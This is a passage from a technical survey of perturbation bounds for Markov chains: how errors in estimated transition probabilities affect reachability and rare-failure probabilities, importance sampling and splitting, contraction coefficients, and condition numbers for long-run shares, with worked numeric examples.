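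The older logic CTL has no such thresholds. Its formulas describe what happens on some path or on all paths from a state, which depends only on the support. A same-support perturbation therefore does not change which states satisfy a CTL formula. If A and B are sets of states defined by CTL formulas, the probability of staying in A until the run enters B is a reachability probability, so the ratio bound applies to every such pair.

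### States that behave alike

Model checkers often shrink a chain by merging states that behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label (for instance, both count as failures) and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. When the probabilities are estimates, a small error can break this equality, so researchers also measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. The bisimilarity distance uses two coupled runs of the chain, one from each state, as in the coupling argument for finite horizons. It is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two runs ever have different labels at the same step.

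*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies when this distance can jump. If we toss a fair coin and a slightly biased one only until each lands on tails, the distance is ε/(0.5 + ε), which is at most 2ε. This takes two tosses on average, so a difference has little time to appear. If we keep tossing forever, the coins disagree at some point with probability 1 even under the best coupling, so any bias makes the distance jump from 0 to 1, even though the possible transitions stay the same. The probability of each fixed LTL formula still changes continuously, but the distance bounds the differences for all formulas at once, so it has to jump.

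Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if some coupling brings the two runs into the same state with probability 1. From then on, the runs can stay together whatever the transition probabilities are. A sequel, *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026), proves that for bisimilar states this condition is both necessary and sufficient for continuity if perturbations may add transitions. For other pairs, the distance is continuous exactly when some coupling makes the runs meet with probability 1 minus the distance. Every pair of runs then either shows different labels or meets. The distance can be discontinuous when runs stay apart forever in states that merely happen to behave alike. In one example, two pairs of states both have distance 0.05, but under a small perturbation one distance grows slightly and the other jumps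 to 1. The test for continuity takes polynomial time, and in experiments with the model checker PRISM it added little to the computation needed for the distances.

Robust bisimilarity can be too strict when the support is known. Two separate absorbing states with the same label never reach a common state, so they are not robustly bisimilar, but no perturbation that preserves the support can make them behave differently. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of states that stay exactly equivalent under every assignment of probabilities to the known transitions, including assignments that set some of them to 0. Two different states form such a pair if they have the same label and every successor of one is the same state as, or forms such a pair with, every successor of the other. This condition does not involve probabilities,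 and it implies that if two states remain exactly equivalent under all sufficiently small perturbations, they remain so under all perturbations. The two coins that we toss until tails are robustly bisimilar but do not meet this condition, because even a small bias makes them behave slightly differently.

If the support is correct and the labels mark the goal set, merging bisimilar states is less risky for reachability alone than the jumps in distance suggest. Bisimilar states have the same reachability probability in the estimated chain, and each state's true probability is within B = (1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1 of it, where |S| is the number of states before merging. Their true probabilities therefore differ by at most 2B. This guarantee doesn't hold without the correct support. For example, in a model that omits the leak, the starting state of a leak chain is bisimilar to a state that never moves,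 although only the state that never moves is safe.

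## Relative error in very small failure probabilities

Suppose a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ per run. A program that guarantees an absolute error of at most 10⁻⁶ could return 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times too high. It could also return 0, which has a smaller absolute error, but we couldn't use it to determine whether the system meets a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

For rare failures we need the relative error, which compares the error with the true value. The usual definition is |ĥ − h|/h, which gives an error of 1 for both an estimate of 0 and an estimate of 2h. In *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, Thiede, Van Koten and Weare use |log ĥ − log h| instead. On this scale, estimates of h/2 and 2h have the same error, and an estimate of 0 has infinite error. For errors of a few percent, the two definitions nearly agree.

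### From ratio errors to relative errors

With the same support and a ratio error of r, the formula with loop-free choices implies that the failure probability changes by at most a factor of (1 + r)^(2m), where m is the number of transient states. This factor is at most (1 + r)^(2|S|), and the bound holds however small the failure probability is. In the earlier example with 50 states and r = 0.001, the absolute error limit of 0.105 is useless for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but the factor of 1.105 means the changed probability lies between 0.90 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.11 × 10⁻⁹.

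A smaller example is a system that fails if three faults occur in succession. Each fault has probability 0.001, and if the next fault doesn't occur, a repair ends the run safely. The failure probability is 0.001³ = 10⁻⁹. Suppose a model gives each fault a probability of 0.0011, so the row error is 0.0001 and the ratio error is 0.1. The model's failure probability is 1.33 × 10⁻⁹, and the ratio bound allows up to 1.1⁶ = 1.77 times the true value. The absorption-time bound allows an error of 0.0001, which is 100,000 times the failure probability. It has to be this large because a row error of 0.0001 could also mean that the model omits a direct transition from the starting state to failure.

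If only k rows are uncertain and we know the rest exactly, the exponent in the ratio bound falls from 2m to 2k, because each loop-free choice contains one transition from each state. *Size limits the sensitivity of kinetic schemes* proves a similar result for the steady state of a network with given transition rates. If a parameter changes by 1 percent, the ratio of two positive steady-state averages changes by at most about 1 percent for each state with an outgoing transition that depends on the parameter, regardless of the network's total size.

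### Relative bounds for long-run shares of time

A failure probability can also be written as a ratio of long-run shares of time. Suppose a run ends when the system returns to its starting state or fails, and a failed system goes back to the starting state one step later. The failure probability per run is then the long-run share of time spent in failure divided by the share spent in the starting state. Bounds on the relative error in these shares therefore also give bounds on the relative error in the failure probability, even when failure is rare.

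Thiede, Van Koten and Weare quote a 1993 theorem by O'Cinneide for chains in which every state can reach every other. If two such chains have the same support and a ratio error of r, each state's long-run share differs between them by a factor of at most (1 + r)^|S|. Like the ratio bound, this bound requires no condition number.

Their own theorem also covers chains with different supports. Take a lower limit for every transition probability that holds in both chains. Then build a chain that moves with these lower-limit probabilities and stops for good with whatever probability is left over. Let q(s, t) be the probability that this chain, started in s, reaches t before it either returns to s or stops. If π and π̂ are the long-run shares in the two chains, then for every state u

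|log π̂(u) − log π(u)| ≤ Σ |P̂(s, t) − P(s, t)| / q(s, t),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different states. The proof moves from one chain to the other in a straight line. At each point on the line, the derivative of log π(u) with respect to P(s, t) is at most 1 divided by the probability of reaching t from s before returning to s. That probability is never below q(s, t), because every chain on the line respects the lower limits.

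A transition from s to t therefore matters little if the chain often gets from s to t by other routes, even if the transition is new. The coefficients 1/q(s, t) are at most twice the smallest that such a bound allows, and computing them all takes about as much work as inverting one matrix. Thiede and colleagues point out that nothing can be said about the error unless the lower limits still leave every state reachable from every other.

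The main example is a ring of states with two valleys, where the chain spends most of its time, and two peaks. The chain moves one state at a time and usually goes downhill. With 40 states, a chain that starts at the bottom of one valley has probability 0.00018 of reaching the bottom of the other before it returns. The two valley bottoms have equal long-run shares, but adding a direct jump from the first to the second with probability 0.0001 makes the second's share 1.55 times the first's. A chain that starts at a peak has probability 0.14 of reaching the bottom of a valley before it returns, and adding a jump of the same probability from the peak to that valley bottom changes the ratio of their shares by 0.07 percent. Eight earlier condition numbers all grow exponentially with the size of the ring, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

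In the three-fault system, the probability of getting from the starting state to failure before returning is the failure probability itself, 10⁻⁹. The coefficient for a direct transition from the starting state to failure is therefore a billion, and adding such a shortcut with probability 10⁻⁹ doubles the failure probability. We can use the sharper theorem to find transitions where errors have little effect, but shortcuts to failure are not among them.

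### How many observations a rare transition needs

A transition probability p estimated from n visits to its source state is typically off by about √(p/n), so its relative error is about 1/√(np). This depends on how often we see the transition rather than on how often we visit the state. For a guarantee, we can use Chernoff's inequality, which says that the relative error exceeds a (for a up to 1) with probability at most 2exp(−a²np/3). Setting this equal to δ gives

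n = 3 ln(2/δ)/(a²p).

For a relative error of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 1,100 expected occurrences. This is conservative, since a normal approximation gives 384. Jegourel, Wang and Sun (2019), in *Importance Sampling of Interval Markov Chains*, write that the number of runs for a relative error of 10 percent must grow in proportion to 100/p. With 100/p runs, one standard deviation of the estimate equals 10 percent of p.

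Showing that a transition is rare takes fewer visits than estimating its probability with small relative error. If the transition has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n visits is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, so after n visits without the transition, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n.

| Probability p | Visits for 10 percent accuracy | Visits without an event to show it is below p |
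|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.1 million | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 billion | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 trillion | 3 billion |

This upper bound is 0.0014 for the mistake that never occurred in the guarded TaxiNet data, close to the mistake's frequency of 0.0015 without the guard. At one run per minute, we would have to watch the system run without failure for about 5,700 years to show that its failure probability is below 10⁻⁹.

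These are visits to the source state, which may itself be hard to reach. In the three-fault system, only one run in a million reaches two faults. Collecting 1.1 million visits to that state takes about 1.1 trillion runs, as many as estimating the failure probability directly.

### A learned chain reproduces the observed failure frequency

A chain learned from ordinary runs estimates the failure probability no better than counting failed runs does, because the chain's failure probability is exactly the fraction of runs that failed. This is true even though the chain can combine pieces of different runs into failures that nobody has observed.

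Suppose we record N runs, K of which fail. Each begins in the starting state and ends when it either returns there or fails. Let n(s, t) be the number of recorded moves from s to t, and n(s) the number of moves out of s, so that P̂(s, t) = n(s, t)/n(s). A run that enters an intermediate state t has to leave it again, so arrivals and departures balance:

n(t) = Σ n(s, t) = Σ n(s) P̂(s, t),

where s runs over the starting state and all intermediate states. For the starting state, the number of departures is N.

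Now imagine N runs of the learned chain, and let v(t) be the expected number of times they leave t. The same balance holds, v(t) = Σ v(s) P̂(s, t), and again v equals N in the starting state. These equations have only one solution, because every recorded state has a recorded route to the end of a run. So v(t) = n(t) for every state. The expected number of imaginary runs that fail is then

Σ n(s) P̂(s, failure) = Σ n(s, failure) = K,

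and the learned chain's failure probability is K/N.

Here is an example with four recorded runs:

- start, A, start
- start, A, B, A, start
- start, A, B, failure
- start, B, start

The chain left A four times, twice for B. It left B three times, once for A and once for failure. So h(A) = h(B)/2 and h(B) = (h(A) + 1)/3, which give h(A) = 0.2 and h(B) = 0.4. Three of the four runs began by moving to A and one by moving to B, so the failure probability from the start is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. The learned chain can fail by going straight from the start to B and then to failure, which no recorded run did, but its failure probability still equals the fraction of recorded runs that failed, one in four.

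The proof only counts moves and does not assume that the system is a Markov chain, so the equality holds even if the real system's next move depends on history that the states don't record. For this one probability, a chain learned from ordinary runs therefore has the same sampling error as direct simulation, with a relative standard error of about 1/√(Nh). If no run failed, it gives a failure probability of 0. A model used to estimate many quantities at once may need more data.

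### Testing components separately

A model can greatly reduce the data needed if we can collect observations in states that ordinary runs rarely reach. Suppose we can test each fault in the three-fault system separately by putting the system into the state just before it. Estimating each of the three probabilities to within 3.2 percent gives their product to within 10 percent. For 95 percent confidence overall, we allow each estimate a third of the 5 percent chance of error. The formula then gives about 14 million trials per fault, or 41 million in total. Direct simulation needs 1.1 trillion runs, about 27,000 times as many.

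Even small tests of each fault are informative. Suppose we run 10,000 trials for each fault and see it ten times. Standard confidence intervals, with the chance of error again split three ways, put each probability between about 0.0004 and 0.00205. The failure probability is then between 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 9 × 10⁻⁹. This range is wide, but from 30,000 full runs without a failure we could only conclude that the failure probability is below 0.0001.

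The saving assumes that the faults are independent given the state, meaning that nothing else about the run changes the probability of the next fault, and that the test reproduces the state as it occurs in service. A common cause, such as a power surge that damages all three components at once, violates independence. If such a surge occurs once in a million runs, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁹. The component tests would not detect the surge, because it raises each fault probability by only 0.1 percent of its value and the tests are accurate only to within 3.2 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that common causes have a probability below 10⁻⁹, we would again need 3 billion full runs, unless we have some other reason to rule them out.

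A shared condition can have the same effect without any single damaging event. Suppose that on one day in a hundred the weather is hot and each fault has probability 0.05, while on other days it has probability 0.0005. Each fault's average probability is still about 0.001, but all three occur together with probability of about 0.01 × 0.05³, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. Including the weather in the state solves the problem, because the faults are then independent given the state.

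Knowing the system's structure can also reduce the amount of data needed. If several transition probabilities depend on a single failure rate, we can estimate that rate from frequent minor failures and use it to calculate the probability of a rare combination of failures.

### Importance sampling and splitting

For a small learned chain, we can solve the equations for h directly. If the chain has too many states for that, we have to simulate it, which is again slow when failures are rare. Rare-event simulation speeds this up in two main ways.

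Importance sampling simulates a different chain in which failure is more common, then corrects for the change. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimator, which weights each failing run by its probability in the original chain divided by its probability in the simulated one, and counts every other run as 0. The expected value of the average over all runs is the true failure probability. In the three-fault system, suppose we raise each fault probability to 1/2. On average, one run in eight then fails, with a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the expected estimate is 10⁻⁹. After only 10,000 runs, the relative standard error is 2.6 percent.

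Importance splitting keeps the transition probabilities unchanged. It divides the states into layers around the goal set and estimates the probability of getting from each layer to the next (*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2025). One version, Fixed Effort, starts each new batch of runs from states where earlier runs entered the next layer (*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2026). In the three-fault system, this amounts to the separate component tests, but in a simulator we can easily store a state and restart from it.

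Importance sampling can need far fewer runs than ordinary simulation. In *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis* (2022), 1,000 runs with importance sampling gave shorter confidence intervals than 10 million ordinary runs in 49 of 50 repetitions, for a failure probability of order 10⁻⁵. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method changes the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely, then corrects for the change. It was tested on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, in the settings that were easiest to check, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the same amount of computing. The language model is itself the system under study, so its output probabilities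 contain no estimation error, unlike those of a learned chain, which only approximates another system.

Importance sampling can fail even when the transition probabilities are exact. A run's weight is a product with one factor per step, and if the average square of each factor is 1.01, the average square of the product over 1,000 independent steps is about 21,000. A few runs may then have very large weights, and a sample that misses them gives an estimate that looks precise but is too low. *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent markov chains* reports an experiment in which traditional importance sampling produced tight confidence intervals, none of which contained the true value. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, avoid the long products for queues in their steady state. They weight each state by the ratio of how often the original system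 is in it to how often the simulated system is, and estimate that ratio with machine learning.

### Confidence intervals that include the model's error

Applying importance sampling to a learned chain adds another problem, because the weights contain the estimated transition probabilities. Jegourel and colleagues show this with a chain that moves from its starting state to an intermediate state with probability a, and otherwise ends safely. From the intermediate state, it fails with probability c and otherwise returns to the start. If the true values are a = 0.0001 and c = 0.05, the failure probability is 5.0 × 10⁻⁶. If the estimates are a = 0.0003 and c = 0.0498, the best possible importance sampling gives every run the same weight, so the confidence interval shrinks to a single number, 1.49 × 10⁻⁵, which is about three times the true value. More simulation cannot correct this, because the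 interval covers only the sampling error within the learned chain and not the error in the estimates of a and c.

They therefore start from an interval for each transition probability. They simulate one set of runs and record how many times each failing run used each transition. This makes the estimated failure probability a function of the unknown transition probabilities, and they search for its smallest and largest values over all chains within the intervals. The search draws random rows of transition probabilities that sum to 1 and stops after 1,000 consecutive candidates fail to improve on either value. Finally, they extend the range at both ends to allow for sampling error.

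The tests used models whose failure probabilities could be calculated exactly. Each estimate used 10,000 runs, and most experiments were repeated 100 times to see how often the 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value. In the small example above, the new intervals always contained the true value, while the ordinary ones never did. The new intervals were wide, however, running from about 0.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

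A more realistic model has 125 states and three types of component, with four components of each type. The system fails if all twelve are broken at once, and every failure rate depends on one parameter, whose true value is 0.1. The researchers used an estimate of 0.0995, with an interval from 0.09852 to 0.10048. This error of half a percent lowers the calculated failure probability by about 5 percent, from 1.179 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.117 × 10⁻⁷, because a run must include many component failures before the whole system fails. The results were:

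| | Average interval | Contained the learned chain's value | Contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 1.104 to 1.171 × 10⁻⁷ | 80% | 27% |
| With transition intervals | 1.029 to 1.216 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% | 75% |

The ordinary intervals contain even the learned chain's own value less than 95 percent of the time, because they underestimate how much the weights vary. Allowing for model error helps considerably, but coverage of 75 percent is still well below the stated confidence, partly because the random search doesn't always find the extremes. In a larger model with 40,820 states, the unknown parameter could be from 0.00082 to 0.00118, but the new intervals contained the true failure probability only if the parameter was between 0.00088 and 0.00112.

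If the supports agree and we know the ratio error, we can avoid the search by combining the sampling error with the ratio bound. On the logarithmic scale the two errors add, so a sampling error of 1 percent and a model error of 10 percent give a total of about 11 percent. Running the simulation for longer reduces only the sampling error.

The lower limits of the transition intervals also need to be chosen carefully. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) notes that if the support is known, one can replace a lower limit of 0 with a sufficiently small positive number. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses a minimum of 0.01 for every possible transition, or 0.0001 in a model of sepsis treatment whose smallest transition probability is about that size. In the three-fault system, a minimum of 0.01 would exclude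 the true fault probabilities and imply a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the true value.

A learned model's errors do less harm if we use the model only to choose where to look for failures and run the real system to check whether they occur. *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments* (2011) does this for a slow computer program. It uses a fast approximation to select the inputs that might cause failure, then runs the original program on a random sample of them to get an upper confidence bound on the failure probability. The bound is valid only if the selected region contains every failure, so it needs a margin for the approximation's uncertainty. For a Markov chain, we can use the learned values ĥ to choose the layers for splitting, then run the real system from one layer to the next. Poor values of ĥ make the layers inefficient but don't bias the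 estimate, provided that we can restore the real system to any state where an earlier run entered a new layer.

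## Mixing and contraction: when error stops accumulating

In many systems, two runs that separate soon meet again, but the coupling argument treats them as separated for good. Suppose a machine's cooling fan switches off with probability 0.1 per step when it is on, and on with probability 0.3 per step when it is off. After a few dozen steps, the chance that the fan is off is almost exactly 0.25, whether it started on or off. The effect of a wrong move in the estimated chain fades just as quickly.

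A chain is irreducible if every state can reach every other. It is ergodic if, in addition, its distribution over states approaches the same limit from every starting state. This limit is the stationary distribution, which gives the long-run fraction of time the chain spends in each state. Mixing is the chain's convergence to this distribution.

### The limit on the distribution error

The contraction coefficient c, or Dobrushin's coefficient, is the largest total-variation distance between any two rows of the transition matrix. The fan has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), so c = 0.6. One step of the chain multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most c, because two runs in different states can move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − c.

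Let e(t) be the distance between the true and the estimated distribution after t steps. If both distributions took their next step with the true rows, their distance would be at most c·e(t). Using the estimated rows for one of them adds at most ε, so

e(t + 1) ≤ c·e(t) + ε.

With e(0) = 0, this gives e(t) ≤ ε(1 + c + … + c^(t−1)), which never exceeds ε/(1 − c) if c is below 1. *Perturbation of the Stationary Distribution Measured by Ergodicity Coefficients* (Seneta, 1988) used this coefficient to assess errors in the stationary distribution. The inequality here also bounds the error at every finite t.

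Suppose the estimated probabilities for the fan are 0.11 and 0.29, a row error of 0.01. Starting with the fan on, we get:

| Steps t | Off, true chain | Off, estimated chain | Difference | tε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.254 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.248 | 0.273 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 10 |

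The difference settles at 0.025, exactly ε/(1 − c). If the fan switched a hundred times less often, 1 − c would be 0.004 and the same row error would give a bound of 2.5, which is vacuous because the difference can never be that large.

The argument also works with the two chains exchanged, so we can use the estimated chain's coefficient ĉ in place of c.

### Blocks of several steps

In a large chain, two distant states often have no next state in common, so c = 1. They may still have common states several steps later. Let c_m be the contraction coefficient of m steps taken together. Mitrophanov (2005), in *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains*, proves that if c_m is below 1, then at every time

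e(t) ≤ mε/(1 − c_m).

One of his examples is a three-state model of an ion channel. A run in the first state stays there with probability 0.999, so c is 0.999 and the one-step limit is 1,000ε. He perturbs two rows, and the larger perturbation is ε = 0.0003. Converted to total-variation distance, the limits are 0.30 for m = 1, 0.083 for m = 10, 0.044 for m = 50 and 0.094 for m = 300. The limit is high for short blocks because runs have too little time to meet, and it rises again for very long blocks because the factor m keeps growing after the runs have almost certainly met. The stationary distribution actually changes by 0.007.

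Mitrophanov also gives a bound for chains whose distance from the stationary distribution is known to fall at least as fast as a geometric sequence. Until that sequence is small enough to be informative, errors add up by the full ε per step. After that, each step's error has a geometrically shrinking effect. For the ion channel, the bound is 0.056.

The coefficient c can itself be sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. In a second ion-channel model, Mitrophanov shifts 0.012 of probability within one row of the transition matrix, which raises the factor 1/(1 − c) from 35 to 61.

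### Condition numbers for long-run shares

If we only need the long-run shares, we can get an exact formula like the one for reachability probabilities. Let π and π̂ be the true and estimated stationary distributions, E the matrix of transition errors, and A = I − P. The rows of A sum to zero, so A has no inverse, but it has a substitute called the group inverse, A#. In an ergodic chain, its entry for i and j is the expected number of extra visits to j, over all time, from starting in i instead of in a state drawn from π. The change in the stationary distribution is

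π̂ − π = π̂EA#.

Researchers have derived many condition numbers from this formula and similar ones, and a survey by Cho and Meyer compares eight. The smallest is half the largest value of A#(j, j) − A#(i, j), over all states i and j, as Kirkland (2003) reports in *Conditioning Properties of the Stationary Distribution for a Markov Chain*. The difference A#(j, j) − A#(i, j) equals π(j)m(i, j), where m(i, j) is the mean first-passage time from i to j. In terms of the row error, no long-run share can therefore change by more than

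ε × max π(j)m(i, j).

The product π(j)m(i, j) is the average number of visits to j lost when an error puts a run in i instead of j. The run takes m(i, j) steps on average to reach j, and a run in equilibrium would have spent a share π(j) of those steps in j. For the fan, the product is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for the off state and 0.75 × (1/0.3) = 2.5 for the on state, so the limit is again 0.025.

Kirkland proves that every irreducible chain has arbitrarily small perturbations that change the long-run share of time spent in some state by more than half the bound this condition number gives. The condition number therefore couldn't be halved for any such chain.

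The sum of π(j)m(i, j) over all j other than i is Kemeny's constant K, the expected number of steps to reach a target drawn at random from the stationary distribution. It is the same for every starting state i. It also equals the sum of 1/(1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the transition matrix other than 1, so it is large if the chain mixes slowly. Breen and Kirkland explain in *A Structured Condition Number for Kemeny's Constant* that K is also a condition number. In our notation, the total-variation distance between π and π̂ is at most εK. For the ion channel, K is about 101 and this bound is 0.030, compared with 0.044 from the best block length above.

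Breen and Kirkland mainly study how errors affect K, and show that no bound proportional to the row error holds for all perturbations. If a chain follows its usual rows only with probability a, and otherwise stays in its current state, K grows by a factor of 1/a. The long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't change, because every state slows down equally.

Ipsen and Meyer (1994), in *Uniform Stability of Markov Chains*, found that all of a chain's stationary probabilities react in essentially the same way to perturbations of its transition probabilities. If one stationary probability is insensitive relative to its size, all are insensitive in absolute terms. But a small one may still change greatly relative to its size, which matters if it belongs to a dangerous state.

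### Long-run properties in model checking

*Verifying the Long-Run Behavior of Probabilistic System Models* (Serrano Llerena, Böhme and colleagues, 2018) applies this kind of analysis to model checking. The user marks the uncertain transition probabilities and sets a limit δ on the sum of their absolute errors. The method computes a condition number κ for each state, and κδ estimates the largest change in the long-run share of time spent in that state. The estimate is first-order, so it omits effects of size δ².

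Their method also handles chains with several closed groups of states. The long-run share of a state is then the probability of reaching its group, multiplied by the state's share of the time within the group. In their example, a company's new mobile app reaches deployment with probability 1/6. An app that does so then moves between being deployed, marked as buggy and under repair, and spends 1/5 of its time deployed. The long-run probability of being deployed is therefore 0.033. This probability has a condition number of 0.067, so a total error of 0.001 changes it by at most about 0.00007. The method leaves transition probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, so no perturbation can create a way out of a closed group.

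(For the deployed group by itself, they give a condition number of 0.5, while the exact derivative gives 0.16. Their printed formula adds up the effect over the three possible starting states instead of averaging it. This makes the limit wider than necessary.)

A larger example uses click sequences from 989,818 visitors to the news site msnbc.com to build a chain with 17 page categories. The "msn-news" category has a long-run share of 0.0084 but the highest condition number, 13.9. A total error of 0.0015 therefore gives a range of ±0.021, more than twice the share. When Serrano Llerena and colleagues perturbed the chain by this total, the share changed by only 0.00003.

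A third example models the sequence of function calls in the word-counting program wc. One function had a long-run share of 0.136 percent, which a perturbation with δ = 0.005 reduced to 0.058 percent. This change was well within the calculated limits of ±7.3 percentage points, but it cut the function's share by more than half. Each of these tests tried only one way of distributing the errors, so the worst case could be much closer to the limits.

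### Why contraction does not carry over to reachability

A limit on e(t) limits the error in the probability that the fan is off at step t. A reachability probability is the probability that the fan has been off at any step so far, which depends on the whole run. In an ergodic chain, every run eventually visits every state, so every unbounded reachability probability is 1. If the estimated chain is also ergodic, the error in these probabilities is trivially zero.

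We can make failure absorbing so that "has failed" means the same as "is in a failure state now", but this removes most of the contraction. The failure state's row puts probability 1 on failure, so its overlap with a working state's row is only that state's chance of failing in the next step. If this chance is 10⁻⁶ in every working state, then c is at least 0.999999 and the limit ε/(1 − c) is at least a million times ε, however quickly the working states mix among themselves.

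With two absorbing outcomes, such as failure and safe retirement, the chain does not contract. A run that starts in one can never meet a run that starts in the other, so c_m = 1 for every m. Only the probability of still being in a transient state shrinks.

Suppose that from every transient state, a run leaves the transient part within k steps with probability at least q. It is then still there after k steps with probability at most 1 − q, after 2k steps with probability at most (1 − q)², and so on. Each block adds at most k steps to the absorption time, so

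T(s) ≤ k(1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …) = k/q,

and the error in the reachability probability is at most εk/q.

The machine with good, worn and critical conditions shows why k sometimes has to be larger than 1. A worn machine cannot fail or retire in one step, so q = 0 for k = 1. Within two steps, the probability of failing or retiring is 0.18 from good, 0.15 from worn and 0.5 from critical. With k = 2 and q = 0.15, the bound is 13.3 steps, while the longest expected absorption time is 10.6.

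### Failure rates in systems that return to normal

Many systems run for a long time, pass through the same few conditions again and again, and fail rarely. For these, the useful number is the failure rate, the probability per step that a system which is still working fails. Mixing does help here. After a short time, the working system has forgotten its starting state, so its failure rate is nearly constant and approximately equal to

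Σ π(s)b(s),

where π(s) is the long-run share of state s, calculated as if failures did not occur, and b(s) is the probability of failing from s in the next step.

Suppose the machine with the fan can fail only while the fan is off, with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶ per step. The fan is off 25 percent of the time, so the failure rate is 10⁻⁶. In the estimated chain, it is off 27.5 percent of the time, so the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The failure probability within H steps is about 1 minus e to the power of −H times the rate:

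| Horizon H | True failure probability | Estimated failure probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0109 | 0.0010 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.009 |
| 1 million | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.035 |
| 3 million | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.013 |
| 10 million | 0.99995 | 0.99998 | 0.00003 |

The relative error in the rate is 10 percent at every horizon, but the absolute error in the failure probability grows at first, then shrinks as failure becomes nearly certain in both chains. If the estimated rate is 1 + r times the true rate, this absolute error never exceeds r/e, or about 0.37r. By comparison, with a row error of 0.01, the finite-horizon bound becomes vacuous after a few hundred steps, and the absorption-time bound is about 10,000.

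This result depends on our assumption that the estimated chain has the right probability of failing while the fan is off. If the row error of 0.01 could also affect that transition, the true probability might be 0.01 instead of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The failure rate would then be about 0.0025, and the machine would last roughly 400 steps instead of a million. Mixing limits the error in the shares π(s), but we need a separate limit on the relative error in the failure probabilities b(s).

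### Absorbing sets in continuous state spaces

When a system's state includes continuous quantities such as position, speed or temperature, the equations for h involve integrals instead of finite sums. Programs can approximate finite-horizon reachability in such systems, but their error bounds grow with the horizon. In *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, Tkachev and Abate (2012) ask when a finite-horizon calculation can replace the infinite-horizon one.

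Let D be a set of non-goal states, such as a safe operating region. Suppose that from every state in D, a run is still in D after m steps with probability at most ρ, for some ρ below 1. These are the k and q from above, with m = k and ρ = 1 − q. If a run that leaves D without entering the goal set counts as finished, stopping the calculation after n steps misses a probability of at most

(m/(1 − ρ)) × ρ^⌊n/m⌋,

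where ⌊n/m⌋ is the number of complete blocks in n steps. For the machine with three conditions, m = 2 and ρ = 0.85, so 118 steps are enough for an accuracy of 0.001. The factor in front is actually unnecessary. A run that enters the goal set later must still be in D after n steps, which has probability at most ρ^⌊n/m⌋, so 86 steps are enough.

Tkachev and Abate call a set absorbing if a run that enters it never leaves, which we have called a closed set. They prove that if D is closed and bounded in the geometric sense, and the next-state distribution varies continuously with the current state, then suitable m and ρ exist exactly when D contains no absorbing set. When D contains none, a run stays in D forever with probability 0.

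If D does contain an absorbing set, we can cut out a small neighbourhood around it and treat runs that enter the neighbourhood as never reaching the goal. To show that this introduces little error, Tkachev and Abate use a function that is zero on the absorbing set and positive elsewhere. Near this set, the function does not increase on average from one step to the next, so a run that starts where it is small is unlikely to reach places where it is large.

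For example, let the next state be 0.5x + 0.1xξ, where x is the current state and ξ is a standard normal random number. The state 0 is absorbing because both terms vanish there. On average, x² falls to 0.26 times its previous value at each step, so a run that starts at 0.01 leaves the interval from −1 to 1 with probability at most 0.01² = 0.0001. If 0.1xξ is replaced by (0.1x + β)ξ for any nonzero β, however small, the noise no longer vanishes at 0. The interval then contains no absorbing set, so the run eventually leaves it with probability 1.

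In a finite chain, a search of the transition graph finds all closed sets. For continuous systems, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) lists computing absorbing sets as an open problem. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends the bounded-horizon approximation to systems with a choice of actions, but notes that end components lose most of their useful properties when there are uncountably many states.

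### Checking mixing from data

We can often confirm from data that a finite chain mixes. If every row is within ε of its estimate, the distance between any two rows is at most 2ε larger than in the estimated chain, so c ≤ ĉ + 2ε. For blocks of m steps, c_m ≤ ĉ_m + 2mε. In the ion-channel model, ĉ_50 is about 0.655. With ε = 0.0003, the true c_50 is at most 0.685, which is below 1, so the true chain mixes.

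Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, study how to learn a chain's transition probabilities from a single long run. The number of observations needed depends on the long-run share of time the chain spends in its least-visited state and on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the chain mixes. Neither is known in advance, but existing methods estimate both from the run, with confidence intervals.

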